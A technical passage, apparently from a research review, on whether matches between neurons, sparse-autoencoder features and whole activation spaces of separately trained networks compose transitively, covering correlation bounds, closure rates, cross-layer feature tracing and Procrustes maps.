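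The product is also a reasonable guess for someone who knows only the two links. *when is correlation transitive* proves that the product is the average result when the three vectors point in random directions. In the 768-dimensional activation space of Pythia-160m, the cosine between two random leftovers has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so about 95% of random chains with two links of 0.7 would have an end-to-end similarity between 0.45 and 0.53. But trained features do not point in random directions, so their leftovers may be correlated.

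They will be positively correlated if all three features are noisy copies of one source. Let z be the source, also with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

a = √s·z + √(1 − s)·n_A,

with the same formula for b and c. Here n_A is noise with variance 1, and s is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the source. If the noise terms are uncorrelated with z and with one another, and s is the same in every network, then every pair of features has correlation s. Two links of 0.7 now come with a direct correlation of 0.7, and adding more networks to the chain costs nothing.

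| Links | Guaranteed minimum | Related only through the intermediates | Noisy copies of one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| two of 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| three of 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| five of 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The assumption of equal noise matters. If the source accounts for different shares s_A, s_B and s_C of the variance, then r_AB = √(s_A·s_B), and the direct correlation is

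r_AC = r_AB·r_BC / s_B.

If both links are 0.7, r_AC is 0.54 when the source accounts for 90% of the variance in B, and 0.98 when it accounts for 50%. If B has no noise, the formula reduces to the product of the two links. A chain may therefore be weak because the intermediate network is poor rather than because A and C really differ.

The assumption of a single source matters even more. When a polysemantic neuron in B links a city neuron in A to a date neuron in C, both links can have correlations of about 0.71 while the direct correlation between the A and C neurons is 0, which is again the lowest value the two links allow. This can happen because the B neuron shares one source with the A neuron and a different one with the C neuron.

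A direct comparison shows which model is closer to the truth. *when is correlation transitive* gives the example of two links of 0.5 and a direct correlation of 0.4. The direct correlation is higher than the product of the links, 0.25, which is some evidence that all three variables share a common factor.

### Errors in composed maps

Maps between whole activation spaces raise a similar question about how errors accumulate. Let X, Y and Z be the activations of A, B and C on the same inputs. Suppose a matrix M carries A to B with error e_AB = ‖Y − XM‖, and N carries B to C with error e_BC = ‖Z − YN‖. The error of the composed map MN has two parts:

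Z − XMN = (Z − YN) + (Y − XM)N.

If N is a rotation or reflection, it preserves lengths, and the composed error is at most e_AB + e_BC. This is the argument behind the true distances of Williams and colleagues. If N is any other matrix, it may stretch the error that M has left, so the limit becomes

‖Z − XMN‖ ≤ e_BC + t·e_AB,

where t is the largest factor by which N stretches any vector. In a longer chain, the stretch factors of all the later maps multiply. Four later maps that each stretch by a factor of 2 can magnify an early error 16 times.

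Large stretch factors arise when two networks represent the same property at different scales. Suppose a property has a standard deviation of 0.1 in B and 1 in C, so that N multiplies it by 10. A map from A to B that misses the property entirely has only a small error, because the property contributes little to B's activations. Applying N makes that error ten times larger, so the composed map from A to C misses a property with a standard deviation of 1.

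Linear regression also shrinks its predictions, and the shrinkage compounds when maps are composed. For three single features with variance 1, the best linear prediction of b from a is r_AB·a, and the best prediction of c from b is r_BC·b. The composed prediction of c is therefore r_AB·r_BC·a, whereas direct regression gives r_AC·a. The two are equal if A and C are related only through B. If the features are noisy copies of one source and every correlation is 0.7, the composed map predicts 0.49a and the direct map 0.7a, so the maps match the same feature but differ in scale. Rotations avoid this problem because they preserve length.

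An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to an item such as a word, an image or a film. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two models give nearly the same dot products between items' embeddings, some rotation or reflection aligns the two sets of embeddings closely. If the root-mean-square difference between the dot products is at most δ and the embeddings have D dimensions, the mean squared distance after alignment is at most δ√(2D). For unit vectors in 768 dimensions with δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.39, equivalent to an average cosine of at least 0.80 between aligned embeddings. The bound is tight, so small differences in dot products can leave noticeable errors after alignment.

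The paper also compares rotations with unrestricted linear maps on film recommendations. Maystre and colleagues trained a model on six months of ratings at a time, for four consecutive months, and aligned the later versions with a fixed reference version. Rotations worked better than unrestricted linear maps for finding similar films and for transferring a genre classifier. Unrestricted maps can fit more closely, but they don't preserve the geometry within each space.

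### The argument for a shared source

Separately trained networks cannot influence each other, so any correlation between them must come from what they have in common, such as their data, architecture and training objective. This makes the shared-source model plausible. But concluding that a chain of matches loses little similarity requires four further premises: that all the networks learn one structure, that each learns it accurately enough for the networks to differ only by a simple transformation, that this agreement extends to individual features, and that whatever remains different about each network behaves like independent noise of roughly equal size.

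The best-known case for a common structure is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its evidence includes a survey of earlier results and a new comparison of vision and language models, which found that larger models agree more about the distances between items. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws the hypothesis as a diagram in which images, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality, Z. The diagram has the same form as the shared-source model, with Z in place of the source z.

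Identifiability theorems support the second premise. A theorem of this kind states conditions under which the data determine a model's representation up to some simple transformation. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove one for contrastive models such as CLIP. These models have an image encoder f and a text encoder g, and training gives a high dot product ⟨f(x), g(y)⟩ to an image x and a text y that belong together, and a low one to mismatched pairs. The score that minimises the training loss is

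log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] + constant,

which measures how much more often x and y occur together than they would by chance. Apart from the constant, this depends only on the data, so two models that reach the optimum on the same data have the same scores.

Gupta and colleagues extend the result to models trained on different data. They assume that each dataset is filtered from one underlying distribution, with images and texts filtered independently of each other. Two optimal models then still agree up to a constant. They also prove that if the dot products agree on a suitable small set of images and texts, a single rotation or reflection maps one model's images and texts onto the other's. Such maps compose exactly. Earlier theorems cited in the paper show that contrastive training can recover the factors behind the data up to a linear transformation.

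Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, start from more general assumptions. They suppose that the data lie near a smooth, connected surface in the space of possible inputs, and that each model gives every point on the surface its own representation, with smooth functions leading in both directions. Let f_A be the function from A's representations back to the data, and define f_B and f_C similarly. The map from A to B is then f_B⁻¹∘f_A, which goes from A's representation to the data point and from there to B's representation. Following this with the map from B to C gives

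(f_C⁻¹∘f_B)∘(f_B⁻¹∘f_A) = f_C⁻¹∘f_A.

The intermediate network cancels out, so the composed map equals the direct one. This is the noiseless shared-source case, with the data as the source.

### What the theorems leave out

Real networks do not satisfy these assumptions exactly. Gupta and colleagues note that CLIP's scores are bounded and limited in complexity by the dimension of its embeddings, whereas the optimal score generally is not. A trained model can therefore only approximate the optimum, and two models may approximate it differently. We cannot determine how large those differences will be from a theorem that assumes a perfect fit.

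The assumption that every data point has its own representation is also strong. An image classifier may represent all photographs of dogs almost identically near its output, since its task is only to name the animal. If A and C distinguish breeds but B does not, f_B has no inverse, and a map through B loses information about breed that a direct map from A to C could preserve.

Syrota and colleagues' theorem also does not imply that the map is a rotation, or even linear. They point out that straight-line distances between representations can differ across models trained with different loss functions. Fitting rotations between such models would leave errors at every link, however well each model had learned the data.

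Matching is also harder when researchers don't know which representations belong to the same input. They can then fit maps only by matching the distances between representations and their distribution. Syrota and colleagues prove that this determines the right map if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement of the data points that preserves the distances and the distribution. If there are symmetries, each fit may return the right map combined with one of them, and these errors combine along a chain. They also show that exact symmetries are exceptional, since an arbitrarily small change to the data's density can remove them. But some contrastive losses spread representations evenly over a sphere, which makes ordinary distances in the representation space nearly useless for telling one rotation from another.

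The step from whole spaces to individual features is the weakest part of the argument, because a network may have no feature in the direction given by a map. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer, where no map is needed, can differ in more than half of their features.

Neurons show a similar gap. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* counts neurons that are mutual nearest neighbours across separately trained models. In language models with between 40,000 and 2 million neurons, the count grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A fiftyfold increase in size would therefore reduce the shared fraction to between about a seventh and a third of its original value. The paper's explanation is that neurons dominated by one feature recur across networks, while others mix features in ways specific to each network. If so, the shared-source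 model fits the recurring neurons much better than the rest, and it fits a smaller proportion of neurons in larger networks.

Broad measures of similarity may hide such differences. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) objects that most evidence for convergence comes from scores computed over whole datasets, which don't measure how models use their representations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that one cannot assess the Platonic Representation Hypothesis until its proponents state which transformations count as harmless. If any invertible linear map is allowed, and each network has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a map can usually fit one network's activations to the other's exactly, whatever the networks have learned. A chain of such maps would also fit perfectly on those inputs, but that would not show that it fits new ones.

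### How far networks converge

Researchers also dispute whether networks converge as far as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can look more similar when they aren't. Similarity indexes such as CKA give positive scores even to unrelated representations, and these chance scores rise with the ratio of neurons to inputs. Studies also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favours models with more layers.

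To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which text belonged to which image, recomputed the highest score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a distance based on the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

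Agreement about neighbours, measured as the share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, held up better. Its correlation with the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement of the original hypothesis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding from the same work that some of the reported alignment may reflect chance correlations instead of a shared reality.

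*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that the comparison mixed up two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, the paper introduces a global measure that also ignores distances. It connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that the two trees share. This overlap also increased with model ability after the correction. The trend weakened as the lengths of the shared links were required to agree more closely, and the same happened with local neighbours. On this evidence, models agree on which items are related across the whole dataset, but much less on how far apart they are.

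Rotations preserve distances, so they don't enlarge errors from earlier matches in a chain. If two models agree on relations but not on distances, no rotation maps one onto the other well, and a more flexible map may enlarge those errors.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree on them because there is nothing closer. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's neighbour lists and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they lengthened the lists in proportion to the collection. They conclude that images and text share broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. They also found that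 the reported rise in agreement levels off for recent language models.

If A's neighbour list overlaps with B's by a share p, and B's with C's by a share q, then A's and C's lists must overlap by at least p + q − 1. Two overlaps of 0.135 therefore do not guarantee any overlap between A and C, and even two overlaps of 0.6 guarantee only 0.2.

Other researchers consider the evidence for convergence stronger. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "overwhelming", though it adds that there is no consensus on what networks converge to. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of networks. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, kept a stable neighbour overlap as the collection grew. The shared-source model is therefore more plausible for networks trained on the same kind of data than for a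 chain that passes between images and text. In such a chain, it may hold for broad categories but not for finer features.

Even among similar networks, the differences may not be independent noise, because two networks with the same architecture or training data may share quirks that a third lacks. If A and C share quirks that B lacks, the direct correlation between A and C will be higher than the shared-source model predicts from the links. If A and B share one set of quirks and B and C share another, both links will be stronger than the common source alone would make them, and the direct correlation will be lower than either link.

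## Tests of chained matches between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

How often chains of matches fail in trained networks is an empirical question, and answering it takes at least three networks and three comparisons. A researcher matches A with B and B with C, composes the two, and then matches A with C directly. The closure rate is the share of composed matches that the direct comparison confirms:

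closure rate = (features of A whose composed and direct partners in C are the same) / (features of A with a composed partner in C).

The earlier example of three features in a plane has a closure rate of 0, although every link has a cosine of 0.77. Two random one-to-one assignments between sets of 16,384 features would agree on only one feature on average, so even a low closure rate can be far above chance. Errors in the direct match can also lower the rate, so a rate below 100% doesn't prove that the chain is wrong. Repeating the direct match on fresh inputs measures how often it gives the same result, and a chain is unlikely to agree with the direct match more often than that.

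### Three ways to compare several networks

One design compares a reference network, A, with each of the other networks to find which of A's features recur elsewhere. If a neuron in A matches one neuron in B and another in C, the design implies that those two also match each other, but it cannot test this because it does not compare B with C directly. It also misses any feature that the other networks share but A lacks.

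A chain compares each network with the next. This suits networks or layers that come in an order, and it shows how far a feature can be followed before the matches become too weak. Even when every link is strong, the chain doesn't test whether the features at its two ends match. Comparing the ends directly as well makes the chain a test of transitivity.

Comparing all pairs of networks provides such a test for every group of three. Five networks form ten pairs and ten groups of three, whereas a reference design or a chain needs only four comparisons. With 98,304 neurons per network, each comparison involves about 9.7 billion correlations, so ten comparisons require about 97 billion and four require about 39 billion. An all-pairs study also has to keep track of which feature matched which, because readers cannot calculate the closure rate if it reports only an average similarity for each pair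 of networks.

### Neurons compared with one reference network

Gurnee and colleagues used the reference design with five GPT-2 medium models (a to e) trained from different seeds. For every neuron in model a, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four models.

A high correlation alone does not show that two networks share a neuron. Two layers might represent the same information in different directions, and with thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of a layer by a random matrix, which is approximately a rotation, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures of neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is

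excess = average over b, c, d, e of (best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

A neuron's excess correlation is its average correlation with its best real counterparts minus its average correlation with its best random mixtures, so averages of 0.75 and 0.2 give an excess of 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, though they note that there is no principled reason for this threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

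These counts describe neurons of model a. For a neuron with partners in b and c, the researchers did not check whether the partner in b would choose the partner in c as its own best match. They did not check the other five pairs among the four models either. The partner in b might not even choose the original neuron in a, because the search ran in only one direction.

The correlations with a do constrain the untested pairs, though, and more tightly than a single chain would. Suppose a neuron has partners in m other networks, with an average correlation of r to them. Scale all activations to variance 1 and add up the partners' activations. The covariance of this sum with the original neuron is mr, which cannot exceed the standard deviation of the sum. If the average correlation between two partners is p, the variance of the sum is m + m(m − 1)p, so

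p ≥ (mr² − 1) / (m − 1).

With two partners, this is the earlier worst case for a chain of two equal links. With four partners and r = 0.7, the partners' average correlation with one another, p, must be at least 0.32, whereas a single chain with links of 0.7 guarantees only −0.02. The minimum is higher because four partners cannot all deviate from the original neuron in opposite directions. If the baseline is positive, an excess correlation above 0.5 implies that r is above 0.5. For four partners, this guarantees only that p is above 0, so a particular pair could still be unrelated.

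One reason to expect better than this minimum is that neurons that matched well in one model tended to match well in all of them. The gap between the best and worst of a neuron's four correlations averaged 0.049 across all neurons and 0.105 across universal neurons. We would expect this if the five models held similarly noisy copies of the same features. It is not conclusive, because a neuron that mixes two properties could correlate equally well with a partner for one property in b and a partner for the other in c.

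The other reason is that universal neurons seem to mix fewer properties than most neurons do. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that responds to one specific property. Other neurons' activations are typically distributed almost like a bell curve, as tends to happen when many unrelated signals are added together. A chain that passes through a universal neuron is therefore less likely to switch from one property to another.

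In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through training. They took five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps and again compared model a with each of the others, using 5 million tokens where Gurnee and colleagues had used 100 million. They scored each pair separately instead of averaging over the four pairs, which gave four sets of universal neurons at each checkpoint.

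| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

These percentages are averages over the sets. A neuron can link models b and c only if it is in both their sets, and the average set size does not determine how many such neurons there are. The narrow spread Gurnee and colleagues observed suggests the overlap is large.

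Nandan and colleagues also found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint. The share was above 90% in the last two layers, while layers 3 to 5 were less stable. A neuron counts as persistent if it has a good match at both checkpoints, even if the match is a different neuron the second time. The figures therefore do not show that individual matches survive training, so they give only limited support for carrying a neuron's label from one checkpoint to the next.

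### Mutual nearest neighbours across model families

The networks in these experiments differed only in their random seeds. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares language models from different families, with different architectures and training data. It counts Rosetta neurons, which are mutual nearest neighbours under correlation, in models with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of Rosetta neurons grows with model size, but their share of all neurons shrinks.

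Models from different families often split text into different tokens, so their activations do not line up. The researchers solve this by averaging each neuron's activations between consecutive points where both models end a token. This permits comparisons that Lan and colleagues had to leave out when they matched SAE features between language models. However, these shared boundaries differ between pairs of models, so the two links of a chain may use slightly different stretches of text. The limits on chained correlations hold exactly only if all three networks are compared on the same stretches.

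Two controls show that the matches depend on what the networks learned. Untrained networks produced few matches, with no clear trend as size increased. When the researchers shuffled the positions in one trained model's activations, so that each neuron kept its values but at the wrong places in the text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

The study also counts neurons that recur in three families, for both language and vision models. It takes the model that two comparisons share and counts the neurons in it that have a mutual nearest neighbour in both of the other models.

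| Three families | Shared model | Pair with no direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 | Pythia | OPT and GPT-2 |
| Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 | OPT | Pythia and Qwen2.5 |
| Pixio, diffusion model, OpenCLIP | diffusion model | Pixio and OpenCLIP |
| DINOv2, diffusion model, OpenCLIP | diffusion model | DINOv2 and OpenCLIP |

The number of neurons matched across three model families follows a similar trend to the number matched across pairs. The paper describes three-family matching as a stricter notion of universality. It is stricter for neurons in the shared model, which must match a neuron in each of the other two models, but for those two models it assumes that matches compose. If a Pythia neuron has a counterpart in OPT and another in GPT-2, all three count as one recurring neuron, whether or not the OPT and GPT-2 neurons are each other's nearest neighbours. The language results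 include three sizes of the OPT, Pythia and GPT-2 group and four sizes of the group with Qwen2.5, so seven more comparisons, one per group at each size, would be enough to measure how often the two counterparts also match each other.

The paper's theory of why neurons recur gives a condition under which these chains would close. It divides the variance of a neuron's activation into the part due to one feature and the part due to everything else, and calls the ratio of the first to the second the feature's isolation score. A score above 1 means the feature accounts for more than half of the neuron's variance, which only one feature can do in a given neuron. So if both neurons in every match have a score above 1 for the same feature, that feature must be the same throughout the chain.

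The earlier neuron that responds equally to cities and dates falls just short of this condition, because each property accounts for half of the variance. If a feature has an isolation score of q in two networks, and the two neurons' other responses are unrelated, the correlation between the neurons is q/(1 + q). A score of 1 gives a correlation of 0.5, and a score of 4 gives 0.8.

The matching rule does not enforce the condition, because two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours with a low correlation. But some evidence suggests that Rosetta neurons in large models come closer to meeting it than other neurons do. The researchers showed a vision-language model the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the images had a single visual feature in common. As network size increased, the proportion of neurons whose images had a common feature rose among Rosetta neurons and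 fell among the others.

In another experiment, the researchers tested how well individual neurons in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript functions from code in several languages. A Rosetta neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that it found every JavaScript function and nothing else. A neuron that also activated on JavaScript but had no mutual nearest neighbour in OPT scored 0.09. This is only one pair of neurons, but it shows how different two neurons with similar labels can be. A chain that passed through the unselective neuron could easily end at a neuron for some other programming language.

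### Features of separately trained SAEs

SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds are a simpler case because they all describe the same activations. But Paulo and Belrose found that two such SAEs share only about 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B and 42% on Pythia-160m. These percentages limit how many features a chain can follow, regardless of the closure rate. If a feature's absence from one SAE were independent of its absence from another, only about 9% of the Llama features and 18% of the Pythia features would have a match at both links. The recurrence pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues found suggests that the true shares are closer to 30% and 42%.

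Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reply that suitable architecture and training can make SAEs much more consistent. They measure consistency by pairing the features of two SAEs one to one and averaging the absolute cosine similarity between the matched decoder directions. This score reached about 0.80 for SAEs trained on a language model's activations.

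This does not directly contradict the 30%, because an average cosine does not measure the share of features that match. An average of 0.80 could mean that 80% of the features are identical and the rest unrelated, in which case chains through the identical features would close perfectly. It could also mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.80. Every pair would then pass a threshold of 0.7, but two links would guarantee a cosine of only 0.28 between the first and last features. The spread of similarities within a pair of SAEs therefore matters more for chains than their average does.

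Paulo and Belrose compared all 36 pairs of nine SAEs. Those SAEs form 84 groups of three, so closure rates could be computed from the same assignments. The 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues form 142,880 groups. In both cases, the shared activation space would also help interpret failures. If the composed and direct partners differed, the cosine between them would show whether the chain had reached a near-duplicate or an unrelated feature.

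Different language models do not share an activation space, so Lan and colleagues paired SAE features across models by correlation, then compared the two sets of matched decoder directions using similarity indexes that ignore rotation. They found significant alignment. These indexes measure how well the whole set of pairs fits together. They do not show whether following a single feature from one model to a second and then to a third leads to the correct match.

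Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, compared three separately trained models that take in video, sound and text together: Qwen3-Omni, Ming-flash-omni-2.0 and MiniCPM-o 4.5. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of each model and selected the features that best predicted the brain activity of people watching a television series, leaving 185, 184 and 190 features. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between all three pairs of models, based on the features' activations at 13,383 moments of the same recordings.

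The average absolute correlations of the matched features were 0.5257, 0.5344 and 0.5068. To check that these were not due to chance, Zhang and colleagues shifted one model's activations in time relative to the other's by every possible amount. The real averages were more than 13 times the largest value any shift produced.

All three pairs are about equally similar, which fits the shared-source model better than a model in which two of the networks are related only through the third. Under the second model, one of the three figures would be close to the product of the other two, about 0.28. But the averages come from the best direct partners in each pair, and a chained match might lead to different partners. Links of about 0.53 are also too weak to guarantee that the two features at the ends of a chain are related.

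The selection of features is another problem, because every feature compared follows the brain's response to the same episodes. Many of them probably rise and fall together, for instance whenever someone speaks. Several features of one model could then match a feature of another almost equally well, and small differences would determine the assignment. The time shifts do not rule this out, because they disrupt the shared rhythm along with all other alignment in time. Shuffling the matches among the selected features would be a stricter control.

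None of these results gives a closure rate for three separately trained networks. Researchers have compared composed and direct matches more explicitly across the layers of a single network.

### Composed and direct matches in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues developed a method called SAE Match and applied it to Gemma 2, a language model with 26 layers. They used published SAEs with about 16,000 features per layer. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they looked for the one-to-one assignment that minimised the squared difference between the weights of matched features. The method needs only the SAEs' weights, not text.

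Matching features by their weights requires the weights to be on comparable scales. Activations in Gemma 2 grow from layer to layer, but the SAEs' decoder directions have similar lengths throughout. The difference in scale is instead reflected in each feature's learned threshold θ, which its input must exceed for the feature to be active. The researchers multiplied each decoder direction by its θ and divided the corresponding encoder row by θ. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives the decoder directions lengths that reflect the size of the activations. The rescaling improved the matches, as measured by the weights and as judged by a language model.

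They then tested composition. From layers 10, 12 and 20, they matched features with every later layer in two ways. The direct method computed a new assignment between the starting layer and the target layer. The composed method multiplied the assignments between neighbouring layers:

P(10 → 13) ≈ P(12 → 13) · P(11 → 12) · P(10 → 11).

GPT-4o had earlier written short descriptions of the features. To judge the results, a smaller version of GPT-4o compared the descriptions of each starting feature and its partner, and gave the pair 1 point if they were different, 2 if they might be about the same thing and 3 if they were about the same thing. Each experiment followed 100 starting features over 16 layers, for about 1,600 judgements.

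Composed matches scored about as well as direct ones between nearby layers, particularly late in the network. They scored lower than direct matches when the layers were farther apart. Similarity to the starting feature declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

The direct assignments gave better partners than the composed matches over the same distance between layers, so some of the loss came from composing the matches. The rest may have come from the network itself, because a feature's meaning may change as the network processes its input, which would make any match between distant layers imperfect.

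One likely cause is that the assignment pairs leftover features even when they don't really match. If a feature has no real counterpart in layer 13, every later link starts from whichever leftover feature it was paired with. A direct assignment from layer 10 to layer 16 skips layer 13 and can still find the right feature. If each link finds the right successor 90% of the time, errors are independent and a chain never recovers from an error, 59% of chains would still be correct after five links and 35% after ten.

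The size of the weight difference could help catch such errors. Between layers 19 and 20, matched features with similar weights usually had similar meanings, and those with very different weights had no similar counterpart. A chain that stopped at poor matches would be shorter but more reliable. The composed assignments in the experiment did not stop at poor matches, so their decline may overstate how badly a more careful chain would do.

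Balagansky and colleagues compared the average scores of composed and direct matches, but did not report a closure rate, which is how often the two methods chose the same feature. Different features can receive the same score, especially because the judging model's instructions were lenient. In one example from those instructions, a description about labelling and classifying data counted as the same as one about identifiers in structured formats. Similar scores at short distances therefore show that composed matches stay on topic, but the two methods may still have chosen different features.

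The results were much worse before layer 10, where the judging model found that almost no neighbouring features had the same meaning. The researchers suggest that early features may respond to several things at once, which makes short descriptions unreliable. They also point to differences between the SAEs, which had an average of 141 features active on each token at layer 2, 59 at layer 3, 125 at layer 4 and 68 at layer 5. An SAE that uses more features per token is likely to divide the token's content differently. When the researchers chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better. Some of the breaks in these chains therefore came from the choice of SAEs, and the same could happen between networks whose SAEs were trained with different settings.

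The experiment matches features between layers of one network, which limits what it shows about matches between separate models. Each layer of Gemma 2 adds its output to a running vector that later layers take as input, so a direction in layer 10 can keep its meaning in layer 11, which lets SAE Match compare weights directly. Two models trained from different seeds have unrelated coordinates, so the method would first need a fitted map between them. Later layers also compute their features from earlier ones, a dependence that separately trained models don't have.

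These differences mostly make it easier to match neighbouring layers. But layers perform different functions, so features can change along the chain for a reason that doesn't apply when comparing the same layer across seeds. The decline after about five layers is therefore not an estimate of how many separate networks a chain could cross.

### Chains that split, merge and fade

Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that a one-to-one assignment also does not show what happens when the number of relevant features changes. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead measured how strongly each feature is connected to every feature of the next layer.

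They trained an SAE variant for this purpose. At each layer, it turns the activations into a short list of active features and uses them to predict the next layer's activations. The next layer's encoder converts this prediction into features, and training pushes these predicted features towards the ones actually active there. Training starts at the last layer and works backwards, so each layer learns to predict features that are already fixed.

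The strength of the connection from feature i in one layer to feature j in the next is the dot product of i's decoder direction with j's encoder row. Dividing its absolute value by the sum of the absolute values for all j gives the share of i's total connection strength that goes to j. A researcher can then follow a feature through the layers by moving each time to the feature with the strongest connection in the next layer.

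In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues found several kinds of chains. A feature in layer 14 that activated on praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor in each of the next three layers, with shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. Each layer has about 20,000 features, so an even spread would have given each feature a share of about 0.00005. A feature for reported speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it, with shares of 0.22 and 0.18. Two features for attributing statements merged into one. A feature for local syntax faded, with the share of its strongest successor falling from 0.17 to 0.07.

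These cases resemble the splitting and merging that keep matches between networks from being transitive. A chain that follows only the strongest successor of the speech feature reaches the content feature and misses the attribution feature, even though the two have similar shares.

Over 20 chains, the strongest successor's share averaged 0.28 at the first step and 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 at the next three. In another kind of SAE, trained to preserve the language model's output, the share fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The links weaken only slightly with depth, but at every step most of a feature's connections go to other features. Multiplying the first four averages puts the strongest path's share of the total at only about 0.4%, though other paths may end at the same feature.

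Concentrated connections are also not sufficient evidence of a match. In one control, the researchers learned a direct map from each layer's features to the next layer's, without passing through the activations. The connections became more concentrated. On average over eight language models, 77% went to the five strongest successors, against 54% for the main method. Yet the direct map was worse at linking features that respond to the same inputs. One layer's feature scores, taken before the selection of active features, explained only 31% of the variance in the next layer's scores, against 59% for the main method.

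A further control measured how much of the similarity arises because layers share a running vector. The researchers used one layer's activations, unchanged, to predict the next layer's, and this explained 32% of the variance. Separately trained networks do not share such a vector, so even a perfect chain through GPT-2 Large would be weak evidence that chains work between models.

Kaneko and colleagues also tested whether linked features have the same meaning. They paired each of 50 features from layer 17 with its strongest successor. One language model described the features from text that activated them, and another judged whether the two descriptions referred to the same concept, without knowing which method had produced them. The judge answered yes for 72% of the pairs, compared with 48% for the alternative SAE and 2% for random pairs.

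This test covered single links. If each link preserved the concept 72% of the time and errors were independent, about 27% of chains would preserve it across all four steps. The real figure could be higher if some features are reliably easy to follow. The meaning could also drift even if every link passes, for example from praise for a performance to praise in general and then to any strong opinion. Kaneko and colleagues did not compare the first and last features of their chains directly. They could do so with the same method, by judging the descriptions of the two features or by connecting layer 14's decoder directly to layer 17's encoder.

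## Tests of composed maps between whole representation spaces

A map between whole activation spaces carries every direction of one space into the other, so a chain of maps does not end or jump to an unrelated feature when a feature has no partner in the intermediate network. Researchers have compared composed maps with direct ones across separately trained models, first for word embeddings in different languages and later for image and text models. The results range from almost no loss to almost complete failure.

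### Fitting and scoring a map

To fit a map from A to B, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and use the paired activations as anchors. Let X and Y hold these activations, with one row per anchor, after subtracting each column's mean. Least squares chooses the matrix M that minimises ‖Y − XM‖:

M = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

XᵀX is invertible only if there are at least as many anchors as neurons in A. With fewer anchors, researchers can use ridge regression, which replaces XᵀX with XᵀX + λI and so favours maps with small entries.

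Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It looks for the matrix Q that minimises ‖Y − XQ‖ subject to QᵀQ = I. Expanding the square gives

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2·trace(QᵀXᵀY).

Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes the trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with nonnegative entries. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is at most the sum of the entries of S. It reaches that maximum at

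Q = UVᵀ.

Swapping X and Y gives VUᵀ, the inverse of Q. Mapping a vector from A to B and back therefore returns it to its starting point, as long as both Procrustes maps use the same anchors. With three networks, the maps from A to B, from B to C and from A to C come from different products, XᵀY, YᵀZ and XᵀZ, so composing the first two need not give the third.

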